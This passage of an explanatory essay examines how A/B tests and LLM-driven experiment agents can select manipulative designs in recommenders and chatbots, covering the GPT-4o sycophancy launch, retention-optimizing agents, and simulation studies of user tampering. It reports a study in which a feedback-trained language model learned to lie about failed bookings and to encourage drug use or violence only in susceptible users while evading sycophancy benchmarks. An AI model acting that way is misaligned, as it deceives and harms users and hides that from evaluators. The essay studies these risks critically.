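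Choosing one model out of five conveys at most 2.3 bits of information. That is far too little to teach a model how to flatter, but it was enough to decide which personality hundreds of millions of people would talk to. The test also gave OpenAI more evidence to weigh against its expert testers' doubts. Without it, OpenAI would have had only good scores on standard evaluations and might have waited.

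The test was a poor check on the training because both relied on what users liked. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts those ratings and the answers users prefer. If users are susceptible to flattery, the model will learn to flatter them and score higher on the test as a result.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That fits the thumbs-up ratings, which people give immediately. It fits the reported return rates less well, because they also favored HH, and daily return is closer to what a company wants in the long run. A longer test would have stopped the launch only if enough people had tired of the flattery and left. Some might have, given the complaints, but people who valued ChatGPT as a confidant might have come back more often.

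### Retention as a goal for chatbots

A smaller company had already combined training and testing to raise retention. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs a chatbot companion app, reported that it had trained a model to predict from users' behavior which replies would keep them talking. The app generated several replies and sent the one the model scored highest. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

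These gains are far larger than the 0.21% gain for which YouTube launched its new ranking. Chai's results clearly meet the first two criteria. But conversation length and retention can rise whether people enjoy a companion or can't stop using it, so the fourth criterion remains open.

OpenAI has since expanded its capacity for experiments by buying Statsig, a testing-software company, in September 2025. It put Statsig's founder in charge of technology for OpenAI's applications. OpenAI also uses hourly retention to check whether updates have made its coding agent, Codex, worse.

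OpenAI has made ChatGPT more agreeable at some times and less agreeable at others. After the April episode, it promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. In August it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend.

By October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the warning set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a friendlier personality. A company can meet such a goal honestly, and OpenAI's spokesperson described returning users as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But the goal gives teams a reason to retry the warmth and validation that had helped HH win.

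### Cases in which the manipulative design lost

Tests have also favored less manipulative designs. Facebook's year-long notification test and YouTube's three-month test of tabloid-style videos both ended in favor of the less pushy version, and Google cut its ad load after measuring ad blindness. In each case the irritating design eventually hurt a metric the company was tracking. Snapchat's night notifications and HH's flattery showed no such harm in the tests used to decide whether to adopt them.

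Other designs disappeared or became less common for reasons outside the tests. Public complaints ended Google's ad labels and the HH update. Instagram took longer to change a setting that exposed teenagers to strangers. According to the districts' brief, Meta knew that making teenagers' accounts private by default would prevent 5.4 million unwanted direct-message interactions a day. In August 2020, its policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching the change. The growth team objected that it would reduce the number of daily teenage users by 2.2% within five years.

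Meta did not launch it that year. It introduced a weaker version for new users under 16 in 2021 and extended private accounts to all teenagers by the end of 2024, while the lawsuits were under way. Public accounts are more a safety problem than a form of manipulation, but the episode shows how a long horizon can work against users. A five-year forecast gave the growth team a stronger argument than a two-week test would have, because the test would have captured only part of the loss.

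YouTube launched one protective change without an A/B test. The change was a classifier built to stop recommendations from showing teenagers large amounts of content that could harm them through repetition. YouTube's former head of mental health wrote that a test would probably be unethical, because the control group would keep getting the riskier recommendations. The districts treat this as proof that YouTube knew its old system was dangerous. It also shows a team acting on a judgment about harm without first measuring the effect on engagement.

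### What the public record leaves out

Lawyers, journalists and companies all choose which experiments the public hears about. The largest platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, while the brief describes only a few. If lawyers could search the records of 200,000 experiments and quoted ten, the number of harmful launches among the 200,000 could be close to ten or in the thousands, and we could not tell which from the quotations alone.

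Selective quotation can also change what a document seems to show. The Tech Oversight Project lists a 2018 Facebook document that linked use of the site to lower well-being. By the group's own description, the document also reported that the effect reversed when researchers followed people over time. A plaintiff could accurately quote the first finding, and Facebook the second.

Companies withhold evidence too. In 2020 Meta asked some people to stop using Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result, according to court filings covered in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). TechSpot reports that the company doubted the study's validity and blamed negative press about social media. That concern is reasonable because participants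 knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better, but Meta could have published the result with that caveat. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that Meta also opposed unsealing the documents. The study concerned Facebook as a whole, so even if it is right, it can't show which launches caused the harm.

Some evidence was never collected. According to the Tech Oversight Project, YouTube employees asked in slides from 2021 how the company was measuring well-being and answered that it wasn't. If a company doesn't measure harm, its records show a manipulative change only as a successful test. Lawsuits tend to make the known cases look more typical than they are, but other cases remain undiscovered because nobody measured the harm.

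Grading individual cases also favors dramatic ones. None of the 83 small launches in the breeding example would have caused a scandal or appeared in a court filing. To detect selection through small changes like these, someone would have to draw a random sample of tested changes, have people score how manipulative each one is without knowing whether it launched, and compare the scores of those that launched with those that didn't.

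## What changes when software agents run the experiments?

People made all the launch decisions described so far, and they could reject a change that won its test because they disliked how it won. Software has gradually taken over parts of their work, starting with the choice of ranking weights. By 2026, agents built on large language models were proposing changes to recommender systems, writing the code and picking what to test on users.

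### Searching for ranking weights

Suppose a feed's ranking formula combines 12 predictions, each with its own weight. Trying five values of every weight in every combination would take 244 million tests. Bayesian optimization needs far fewer, because it uses a statistical model to predict the results of combinations nobody has tried. It repeats four steps:

1. Test a batch of settings on separate random groups of users. The first batch is spread across the allowed range.
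2. Fit a Gaussian process to all results so far. This model assumes that similar settings have similar effects, and it gives a predicted effect $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for every untested setting.
3. Score the untested settings by how much each could improve on the best effect so far, $b$.
4. Make the highest-scoring settings the next batch.

A common score is the expected improvement,

$$\text{EI} = (\mu - b)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - b}{\sigma}$$

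where $\phi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the area to its left. Suppose the best effect so far is +0.10%. A setting with a predicted effect of +0.10% and an uncertainty of 0.02% scores 0.008. One with a predicted effect of only +0.05% but an uncertainty of 0.15% scores 0.038, so the method tests it first. It will probably do worse, but it could do much better.

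In A/B tests, $b$ is itself a noisy estimate. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2019) derives a version of the score that accounts for this noise and for limits on other metrics. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) adds an offline simulator, because a company can run only a limited number of live tests at once.

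Long-term goals make the method slow, since each round has to wait for the last one to finish. Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, describe Meta's solution. One long test runs for about two weeks on settings scattered across the range. Alongside it, a series of short tests tries new settings every few days. A single model learns from both:

$$\text{Cov}\,[f_t(x),\, f_{t'}(x')] = K_{t,t'}\; k(x, x')$$

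Here $f_t(x)$ is the effect of setting $x$ in test $t$, $k(x,x')$ is large when two settings are similar, and $K_{t,t'}$ measures how closely the results of two tests are related. The short tests help identify which settings to try, and the long test corrects their estimates where early effects differ from long-term ones. In one toy example, the best value of a setting was about 0.15 based on short-term results and 0.6 based on long-term results. The design cut experimentation time by more than 60%, and the system has produced over 30 major launches a year.

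Feng and colleagues assign users to new groups in every short round, so the leftover effects of earlier settings are spread equally across groups. As with the daily reassignment in the earlier habit example, a setting gets no credit for habits it built in previous rounds. But the long test keeps each person on one setting for two weeks, so habits affect its results. The model can then steer the search toward habit-forming weights, even among settings that have run for only a few days.

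A person often reconsiders the objective between rounds of experiments that last days, but when rounds last hours, the software runs all of them alone. New users of the system commonly forget to specify a constraint. For example, an engineer who asks only for better video quality may get a setting that uploads every video at high quality, which causes uploads to fail on slow connections.

### YouTube's two agents

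Bayesian optimization can adjust only the numbers that someone has listed. The YouTube system built by Wang and colleagues can also rewrite the ranking model's code, so it searches over the whole configuration in their bi-level problem. Its two agents share an Experiment Journal, which records every configuration with its offline scores and any live results. The work goes as follows:

1. An engineer presents a research idea to the offline agent.
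2. The offline agent starts a new run every day and wakes every five minutes. It proposes code changes with a short explanation of each, trains the resulting models and scores them on logged data.
3. Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates in the journal. It moves the most promising into live tests and ends the tests of those that have dropped out of the top group.
4. The online agent writes the live results into the journal, where both agents use them for their next proposals and rankings.
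5. An engineer reviews the metrics from the live tests.

People act only at the first and last steps. The offline agent works in three specialist roles, one each for the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights in training), the model's architecture and the reward. It typically proposes edits to about 10 lines of a 1,000-line file. Unless it was told to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation, the agent tended to make tiny changes, such as raising a learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11.

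The online agent's guardrails are also instructions in its prompt, such as to keep a certain metric from rising more than 1%. A language model may misapply these instructions, so the engineer's final review still matters.

Wang and colleagues report that their agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while people run 1 to 10. These experiments take no engineer time, and the language model cost about $20,000 over six months. On the main page the agents worked on, four of their changes clearly raised YouTube's site-wide metric, by 0.05% or 0.06% each. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches of the previous six months on that metric, and 73% on the metric for the page itself. One change to the architecture raised the page's metric by 0.12% but had no detectable effect on the site as a whole.

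The agents' individual improvements are therefore somewhat better than typical manual ones, but the larger difference is in the number of tests. Running 20 times as many tests makes selection about 20 times as strong only if each test keeps as many users as before. Suppose a team in the breeding example goes from 5 tests a week to 100, or from 260 a year to 5,200. With tests of the same size, the correlated trait rises by 112 standard deviations a year instead of 6. If the team has to divide the same users among all those tests, each test becomes so noisy that only 2.8% of changes launch, with a mean true gain of 0.025% instead of 0.065%. The trait then rises by about 14 standard deviations a year, compared with a typical drift of 12. Selection is about two and a half times as strong as before, but its effect is no easier to distinguish from chance.

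YouTube probably falls between these cases. Its agents screen candidates offline before using live traffic, and the figure of 100 experiments a week doesn't separate live tests from offline training runs.

### When an agent rewrites the reward

YouTube's ranking model learns from a reward, a number computed from how a user responded to a video. The old reward had the form $(A + B) \times C$. The agent multiplied it by a new factor:

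$$N = \max\left(m,\; 1 - \frac{\max(0, x)}{c}\right)$$

The paper does not give the signal $x$ or the constants $m$ and $c$, and says only that the new factor captures whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. If, as a guess, $x$ is the number of minutes since the user last touched the screen, with $m = 0.2$ and $c = 30$, a video worth 10 points would earn 5 after 15 idle minutes. Such a rule could stop the model from earning rewards for videos that play to someone asleep, but it could also favor videos that keep people tapping. The new reward raised the site-wide metric by 0.05% and the page's metric by 0.17%, which is consistent with either effect.

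The agents also replaced the model's optimizer, which raised the site-wide metric by 0.06%. The two launches look equally important on that metric, but their possible effects on users differ. A new reward changes what the model is trained to maximize, so a single launch decision can redirect all later training, whereas a better optimizer helps the model maximize the reward it already had. Because YouTube's model is a long-horizon learner, it will optimize for whatever later behavior the reward counts, including behavior that its own recommendations cause.

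A reward is also harder than an optimizer to check before a live test. The agent can compare two optimizers by their prediction error on the same task, but this doesn't work for rewards, because predicting only clicks is an easier task than predicting clicks and satisfaction and will produce a lower error. The agent therefore forms a hypothesis, such as that videos people share also get more watch time, and checks in the logs whether the new model's scores correlate with long watches. Correlations like these can mislead in the same way as a surrogate index fitted to differences between users.

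For one launch, the agent skipped offline checks and tuned four numbers in the reward using only live tests. In two weeks it found a combination that improved both the page's metric and the site's, which people had failed to do in several months.

### How far other companies' agents go

Other systems differ mainly in where people intervene. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that improve the ranking of search suggestions at Meta. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a similar system for DASHEN, NetEase's gaming-community app. At the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, *AgentX* (2026) covers the main feed and local services, and *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) covers shopping recommendations. In *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an agent adjusts live recommenders at Meta.

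| System | What the agents do | Live result | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE Agents | Propose, code and train model changes, and test them offline | Search volume +0.23% | The objective, the final model, the live test and the launch |
| AutoLR | Research, code, train and package changes after offline tests | Nine launches, eight of which raised viewing time by 1.0% to 1.7% | Which packages get a live test, and which launch |
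| AgentX | Propose and code changes, run live tests and judge the results | 10 launchable changes from 374 ideas; time in the app +0.561% | Which ideas proceed to coding, and what to do when a guardrail is breached |
| A/B Agent | Design a sales strategy and refine it through live tests | Value of goods sold +4.8% | Whether a strategy poses a system-level risk |
| CORAL | Change settings of the live recommender every three days | Viewing sessions +0.16% | Nothing for each change; a person supervises the loop |

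Software agents can produce larger gains than engineers by running more experiments, even when a smaller share of their ideas succeed. In the *AgentX* comparison, 2.7% of the agents' ideas became launchable, compared with 5.1% of an engineer's. But each agent ran about 12 experiments at once and an engineer 1.5, so an agent produced 3.7 times as much additional app time per week. A/B Agent's strategy gained more than the human experts' (4.8% against 2.7%) and took 8 days instead of 14. However, the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap widely, and the agent's figure is the best of five attempts, so the winner's curse probably inflates it.

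These papers report changes in use, sales and cost, and none of these results measures manipulation. Some are ambiguous even as signs of quality. Search volume can rise because suggestions are more useful or, as in the Bing test, because people need more searches to find what they want. In the MLE Agents test, measures of what people did after searching also pointed upward, which makes it less likely that people were struggling to find what they wanted, but the test lasted only a little over a week.

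### Shorter rounds and softer guardrails

An agent that learns from live results improves faster if the results arrive sooner, so automation creates pressure for short tests. A/B Agent spent one or two days on each strategy. CORAL acts every three days and remembers its last three cycles, or nine days. YouTube's holdout on tabloid-style videos took up to three months to show that ranking them lower raised watch time. An agent with nine days of memory would have seen only the early loss and reversed the change.

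Short rounds have mixed effects on manipulation. They do little to reward designs that build habits slowly, but they favor designs that bait or hurry people into acting at once. Meta's parallel long test partly remedies this by giving the fast search some information about what happens later.

Agents also need a rule for weighing gains against harms, and some of the rules are softer than a guardrail in the usual sense. A/B Agent compares its tests by the score

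$$U = \sum_{j} w_j\, \Delta_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k} w_k \max(0, -\Delta_k)$$

The first sum adds up changes in the core metrics, and the second counts only losses on the guardrail metrics. The changes $\Delta$ are adjusted for statistical confidence, $w$ is the weight of each metric, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily losses count. With equal weights and $\lambda = 2$, a strategy that raises sales by 4% and cuts watch time by 1% scores 2, which beats a strategy that raises sales by 1.5% with no guardrail losses. Before testing, the system rejects strategies that break critical constraints, and it looks for alternatives when a guardrail fails. But the reported guardrails are watch time, live-stream sales, and platform-wide sales and orders, and a misleading offer that sold more goods could improve all four.

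AgentX combines several business goals into one estimate of long-term value, so gains on some can offset losses on others. It blocks changes that cause severe losses and sends those that cause moderate losses to a human reviewer. A change with a large enough benefit can still proceed as an exception. This keeps noise in one metric from blocking good changes. It also means the reviewer already knows the size of the gain when deciding, much as OpenAI already had the HH model's good test results when its testers objected.

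AutoLR is stricter in design. A change that worsens a protected metric beyond its limit fails, however much it improves the main score.

### Fewer informal vetoes, more records

Engineers who propose changes by hand can leave out tricks they find distasteful without telling anyone. In the earlier worked example, a modest amount of this restraint was enough to cancel the effect of selection. A language model trained not to deceive people might also decline to write a fake countdown timer, but it has less reason to object to changing a ranking weight or a reward formula, where any manipulation would appear only in how users respond.

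The agents' memory could make their proposals resemble past winners, including in any unwanted trait that helped those proposals win. A/B Agent stores past strategies and their outcomes in a searchable tree, and YouTube's agents read the journal before each round. Engineers also learn from past wins but remember fewer of them.

An engineer who spent half an hour reading each proposal would need 50 hours a week to review 100 experiments. Human review can also be narrow. Of the 268 ideas that failed review at Kuaishou, 64.7% failed because another experiment was already using the same setting or had a conflicting claim on traffic. Weak hypotheses, risks to guardrails and likely null results together accounted for 1.2%, or about three ideas. Dishonesty toward users was not a listed reason, but most of the ideas concerned details of ranking, so few may have raised the issue.

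For such details, the informal veto was probably never strong. An engineer who reads that a new layer multiplies two signals can't tell from that whether users will regret what they watch. The veto matters more for notifications, wording and rewards. In one *AgentX* case, the agents added a signal based on whether people shared, saved or replayed a video. *AgentX* warns that "bait-like content" can also trigger these actions. A reader can recognize that risk before any test, from the description of the signal.

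People can also have more influence by correcting an objective than by judging changes one at a time. The first version of Meta's search agents optimized the accuracy of click predictions. Engineers noticed that this rewarded the model for predicting obvious clicks by people who already knew where they wanted to go. They gave 70% of the weight to what users did after the click, and the new objective applied to all 1,097 candidates in the next campaign. But an objective covers only what someone has thought to include. The winning model made the search page slower to appear, and Li and colleagues point out that an agent optimizing only quality won't flag such a trade-off on its own.

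Software can apply written guardrails to every candidate, including the hundredth in a week. Written guardrails also leave evidence of what a company chose to protect, which an engineer's unwritten unease about a design does not.

Agents can keep much better records than people do. YouTube's journal includes failures as well as launches, and each proposal comes with a stated reason. Meta's search team can replay its model one accepted change at a time. An auditor could use such records to score tested changes blind, as suggested earlier, which is nearly impossible when nobody wrote down the rejected ideas. The stated reasons may still be wrong, because an agent can explain why it expects a change to work without knowing why users later responded.

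Automatic records can also be incomplete or misleading. AutoLR accepts a change when a single offline run beats the current version by a fixed margin, and later changes build on it. The system had an option to adjust the margin for noise, but it was switched off. Zhang and colleagues describe the danger as a "KEEP ratchet", in which lucky results accumulate in the code while the log shows steady progress. That apparent progress gives engineers less reason to look closely at what they are launching. When the NetEase team audited several months of its own logs, it found usable guardrail records for only part of one feed and none for the other. It also couldn't reliably trace the nine launches to the offline experiments that produced them.

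## Does selection by human teams do the work of reinforcement learning in arguments about manipulation?

Stuart Russell's claim that feed algorithms learn to change their users is one of the best-known examples of how an AI system might manipulate people without anyone telling it to. The claim makes sense only if the algorithm learns to optimize long-term outcomes. A feed that runs on click predictions doesn't do this, so something else would have to. The obvious candidate is the process in which teams run experiments and decide which changes to launch.

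### Russell's argument and the myopia objection

Russell made the argument in a 2019 book and again in his BBC Reith Lectures. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies design feed algorithms to maximize clicks or time on the platform.
2. An algorithm gets more clicks from people whose behavior it can predict, because it can show them what they will click.
3. What people see changes what they want, and some changes, such as a move toward extreme political views, make them more predictable.
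4. An algorithm that maximizes an objective learns to take any action that raises it, including actions that change its environment.
5. The user's mind is part of that environment, so the algorithm learns to make users more predictable.

According to Computing's *Social media*, Russell said in the lectures that the algorithm, like any rational entity, "learns how to modify the state of its environment". Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) had argued more conditionally that a sufficiently sophisticated algorithm could learn to manipulate its users, partly because platforms hold so much data about them.

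The argument's weak point is its assumption that the algorithm will take any action that raises clicks, however late the clicks arrive. Suppose someone clicks 30% of moderate posts and 20% of extreme ones, but would click half of the extreme ones after seeing 20 of them. Over 100 posts, a feed of moderate posts gets 30 clicks, while a feed of extreme posts gets 44, about 4 from the first 20 posts and 40 from the rest. A long-horizon learner could learn to show the extreme posts, but a myopic learner would keep showing moderate ones because it optimizes only for the next click.

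A myopic learner will show extreme posts if they already get more clicks today, whether or not they make people more predictable. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* suggests distinguishing this explanation from the one based on predictability by asking whether training would pick a different model if extreme content did not make people more predictable. The commenter guesses that it would pick the same one, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

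The effect may also be small. Changing what people want is probably slow and difficult, so even a learner that optimizes for the long term might gain more by matching their present tastes better. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher writing around 2021, found the widely read arguments for worrying about recommenders unconvincing and said that even medium-quality data should outweigh armchair theories. He considers deliberate planning in new situations the core of the alignment problem, and he argued that recommenders don't do it.

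A system that never plans can still change people. In the model that Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyze, a person's tastes move toward items they like and away from items they dislike:

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q$$

Here $p_t$ is a list of numbers describing the person's tastes, $q$ describes the item in the same terms, and $\eta$ sets how fast tastes change. The product $p_t^\top q$ measures how much the person likes the item, from −1 to 1, and $\propto$ means that the result is rescaled to length 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, a person's liking for an item rises from 0.1 to 0.56 after 20 viewings and to above 0.99 after 50. Repeatedly showing one mildly liked item is close to the best possible policy in this model, so planning would add little. The model leaves out boredom, but if tastes behave even roughly like this,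 a shift in users' tastes is not evidence that an algorithm was pursuing one.

### The outer-loop reply

Carroll and colleagues, who proposed the four axes of manipulation, answer the myopia objection by arguing that training is not the only optimization. A company also retrains its models, tunes their settings and keeps the changes that raise profits. This may push toward long-term manipulative strategies even if every model predicts only short-term metrics. They cite toy experiments by Krueger and colleagues that show such an effect is possible.

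The reply replaces Russell's premise about what algorithms learn with the premise that companies keep the versions that raise their metrics, whatever the mechanism. A retention test favors versions that bring users back, however predictable those users are. Tests of prediction error on stored data don't favor making users predictable either, because every candidate model is scored on the same past behavior, which it cannot change. The new premise therefore supports a different conclusion, that products will come to change users in ways that raise retention. It supports the claim that users will become more extreme or predictable only if such users come back more.

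Carroll and colleagues also point out that some troubling behavior doesn't require a long horizon. A click predictor can learn that angry or sensational posts get clicks and rank them higher. This would fit with the spread of such posts and with platforms having had to rank them lower by hand, although supply and demand among creators and readers could also explain much of it.

### Longer horizons can add manipulation or remove it

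If the outer loop stands in for a long-horizon learner, its effect depends on how long its horizon is. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues find that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and allows more time for the gains from influence to outweigh the reward given up to exert it, but also exposes harm that takes time to appear.

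In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, the running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so influencing him scores higher than leaving him alone from the third step on. Clickbait, by contrast, is the best choice for a system that optimizes only one step ahead, but a bad one for a system whose horizon is long enough to include people's loss of trust. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore reward the system for encouraging addiction.

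In another example, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps. It then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on into negative numbers, while leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influence scores higher over horizons of 6 to 15 steps and lower over any other. If each step were a week of an A/B test, a version with these effects would lose a five-week test, win a ten-week test and lose a sixteen-week test.

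Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for simple models in which the user can change once and never change back. If the changed user yields a higher average reward in the long run, changing them is optimal over any sufficiently long horizon. A company that extended its tests indefinitely would therefore select any lasting change that made users more profitable.

### What long-horizon learners do in simulation

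*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated users to show what reinforcement learning can do when changing people increases engagement. It compares a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one over sessions of ten steps. Each simulated user had a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and gradually adopted tastes that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. Users with certain tastes were designed to choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people toward those tastes.

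They scored the content that each recommender delivered by the tastes users had at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations:

| Content judged by | Myopic recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

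The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement, but its users ended up with content they would not have wanted earlier. It drove most of them to the same small range of tastes. The myopic recommender pushed people in the same direction, but much less strongly. The researchers acknowledge they chose a setting in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive, so the results show that such behavior is possible, but not how common it would be.

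Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a strategy with distinct stages. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing every time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicked 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each post from the opposing side made users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. With left-wing users, the trained recommender behaved as follows:

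1. It spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out the person's politics.
2. It spent most of the second quarter showing right-wing posts, which the person rarely clicked.
3. It spent the second half showing mostly left-wing posts to a person who was by then more partisan.

It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrist posts to centrists, whom it could not polarize. The strategy also appeared with types of user that were absent from its training.

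Polarizing a user can increase total clicks. Showing a strong left user 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks. Suppose instead that eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the user's click rate on the remaining 22 posts to the limit of 75%. The eight posts get 0.8 clicks and the other 22 get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The advantage was small in the simulation, because a simple policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then repeated the source with the best record got about as many clicks. Training still repeatedly settled on the polarizing policy. This means training can select a harmful policy even when a mostly harmless one would have done nearly as well.

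Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering by a counterfactual, much like the forum commenter's. A recommender exploits tampering if the same training would have produced a recommender that behaves differently had its recommendations not affected users' later preferences. Companies can run a version of this test on their own launches by checking whether a winning version still wins when users are reassigned between versions each day, so that the changes it causes in users don't count in its favor.

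### A language model that looked only one step ahead

A chatbot can learn to manipulate users without optimizing over a long horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with the users, and training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

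The model had received safety training, but within a few rounds it learned harmful behavior that earned good ratings. It told users their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, and it encouraged users in therapy-like conversations who wanted to take drugs or turn to violence. These conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

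In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Simulated users may be more gullible than real ones, but the result requires only that a small minority of real users reward such encouragement.

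Once a model can target susceptible users, an A/B test can favor its doing so. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit makes 2% of users 10 percentage points more likely to return the next day, and everyone else 1 point less likely. A chatbot that encourages everyone changes the average return rate by $0.02 \times 10 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.78$ points and fails its test. A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users raises it by 0.2 points. If half of all users normally return, a test needs about a million people in each group to detect that gain reliably, which is feasible for a large platform. The team would see a small improvement and no apparent downside.

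### Selection and reinforcement learning compared

| | Selection by experiment | Reinforcement learning in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The length of the test, or longer with a surrogate index | The discount factor and the training data set it |
| Credit assignment | One set of results for each version | A reward for each recommendation or reply |
| Candidates tried | 100,000 or more tests a year at the largest platforms | Potentially a new choice on every screen |
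| Targeting | The same version for everyone, unless the version personalizes | Different behavior for each kind of user it can recognize |
| Multi-step strategies | Only those that the proposals contain or set off | It can discover them step by step |
| Human understanding | People can inspect and reject each change | People see the reward and the results, but rarely the strategy |

Selection by human teams can have a longer horizon than the ranking algorithm they are adjusting. YouTube's ranking function learns from a few days of viewing records, while a holdout can follow people for a year or more. It is much harder for teams to match reinforcement learning at credit assignment. A test can show that a version raised retention, but not which of a thousand recommendations brought a particular person back. A reinforcement learner can credit each recommendation with the clicks that followed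 it, for each kind of user.

This matters most for strategies with several steps. If each of 30 recommendations can come from any of three sources, there are $3^{30}$, or about 200 trillion, possible sequences. A company that tested 100,000 of them a year would need two billion years to try them all. A reinforcement learner avoids this search because it learns which situations are valuable and can then look for recommendations that lead to them.

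Product teams can skip this search by thinking of a strategy in advance, but then someone can object to it. An engineer who read a proposal to "make left-wing users angry for a week, then show them what they like" would know what it meant. When a learner discovers the same strategy, there is no proposal to read, because the strategy exists only as a pattern in the learner's numbers.

### Can a few hundred bits build a strategy?

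One objection to the outer-loop reply is that launches supply too little information to build complex behavior. In the breeding example, 1,000 tests yielded about 410 bits. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender can face about 1.6 million situations, counting every combination of posts shown and posts clicked. Specifying which of three sources to use in each situation takes about 2.6 million bits. On this view, the outer loop can tune the settings of a system that people designed but can't invent a strategy that nobody designed.

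The doubt is sound if selection has to supply every detail, but the model inside the product can supply most of them. Suppose, in the same simulated world, that a feed uses a myopic click predictor and a team wants to show people other viewpoints. The team tests a rule that picks eight early posts from the side the user clicks least. For the strong left user, the rule reduces clicks by 2.4 over those eight posts, but it also makes the user more partisan. The click predictor, which hasn't changed, then shows the user left-wing posts, which they are now more likely to click. Total clicks rise from 12 to about 17, and the team launches the rule.

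The outcome resembles the reinforcement learner's strategy, although no one in this example planned to polarize anyone. The team followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and its launch decision supplied at most one bit of information. The predictor selected what to show each person.

Launching even a temporary change can have large effects on an inner model. According to Luo and colleagues, one week of promoted clips in the bedtime campaign changed what the recommender showed people for weeks afterwards. A team can therefore redirect a model's later behavior without specifying what that behavior should be.

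### Three claims that need different premises

The most modest claim is that selection can favor manipulative features. This requires proposals that differ in how manipulative they are, a metric that improves with manipulation during the test period, tests precise enough to detect that improvement, and reviewers who approve the winners. It doesn't require planning, personalization or reinforcement learning. The claim is well supported by the arithmetic of selection and by OpenAI's decision to launch a flattering version of GPT-4o because users responded well to it, but nobody knows how often such launches happen.

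A stronger claim is that selection can produce manipulative policies tailored to each user. This also requires a component that responds to individual users and has learned, or can learn, what works on each of them. Launch decisions can favor such a component, as in the chatbot example, but the component itself has to do the tailoring. The claim is plausible, since feeds and chatbots already personalize and a language model learned to target 2% of its simulated users. But the language model result came from a training experiment, and no public case shows a company's tests selecting individually targeted manipulation.

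The strongest claim is that selection can produce a system that plans to manipulate. This requires some part of the product to represent how its actions will change a person and to choose actions for that reason. A click predictor that only estimates the next click will not gain that ability through any sequence of launches. Krueger and colleagues' learners passed up immediate rewards, but they did so by habit, without any model of the future. If the product contains a capable language model, the ability may already be present, and tests could favor versions that use it.

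Even then, evidence of planning is hard to interpret. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, the model often seemed willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. They call this motivated reasoning, since the model almost always found a way to justify what training had rewarded. Because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, they draw no firm conclusion about intent.

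Selection by human teams can replace reinforcement learning in an argument that products will become more manipulative, but not in an argument that algorithms will learn to scheme. This matters because Russell uses feeds as a warning about what more intelligent algorithms would do. If a feed manipulates people because a company kept whatever raised retention, that is evidence about companies and their metrics. It is weaker evidence that a more capable algorithm would discover manipulation by itself, although the same company would presumably test that algorithm on the same metrics.

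### Who intends the result?

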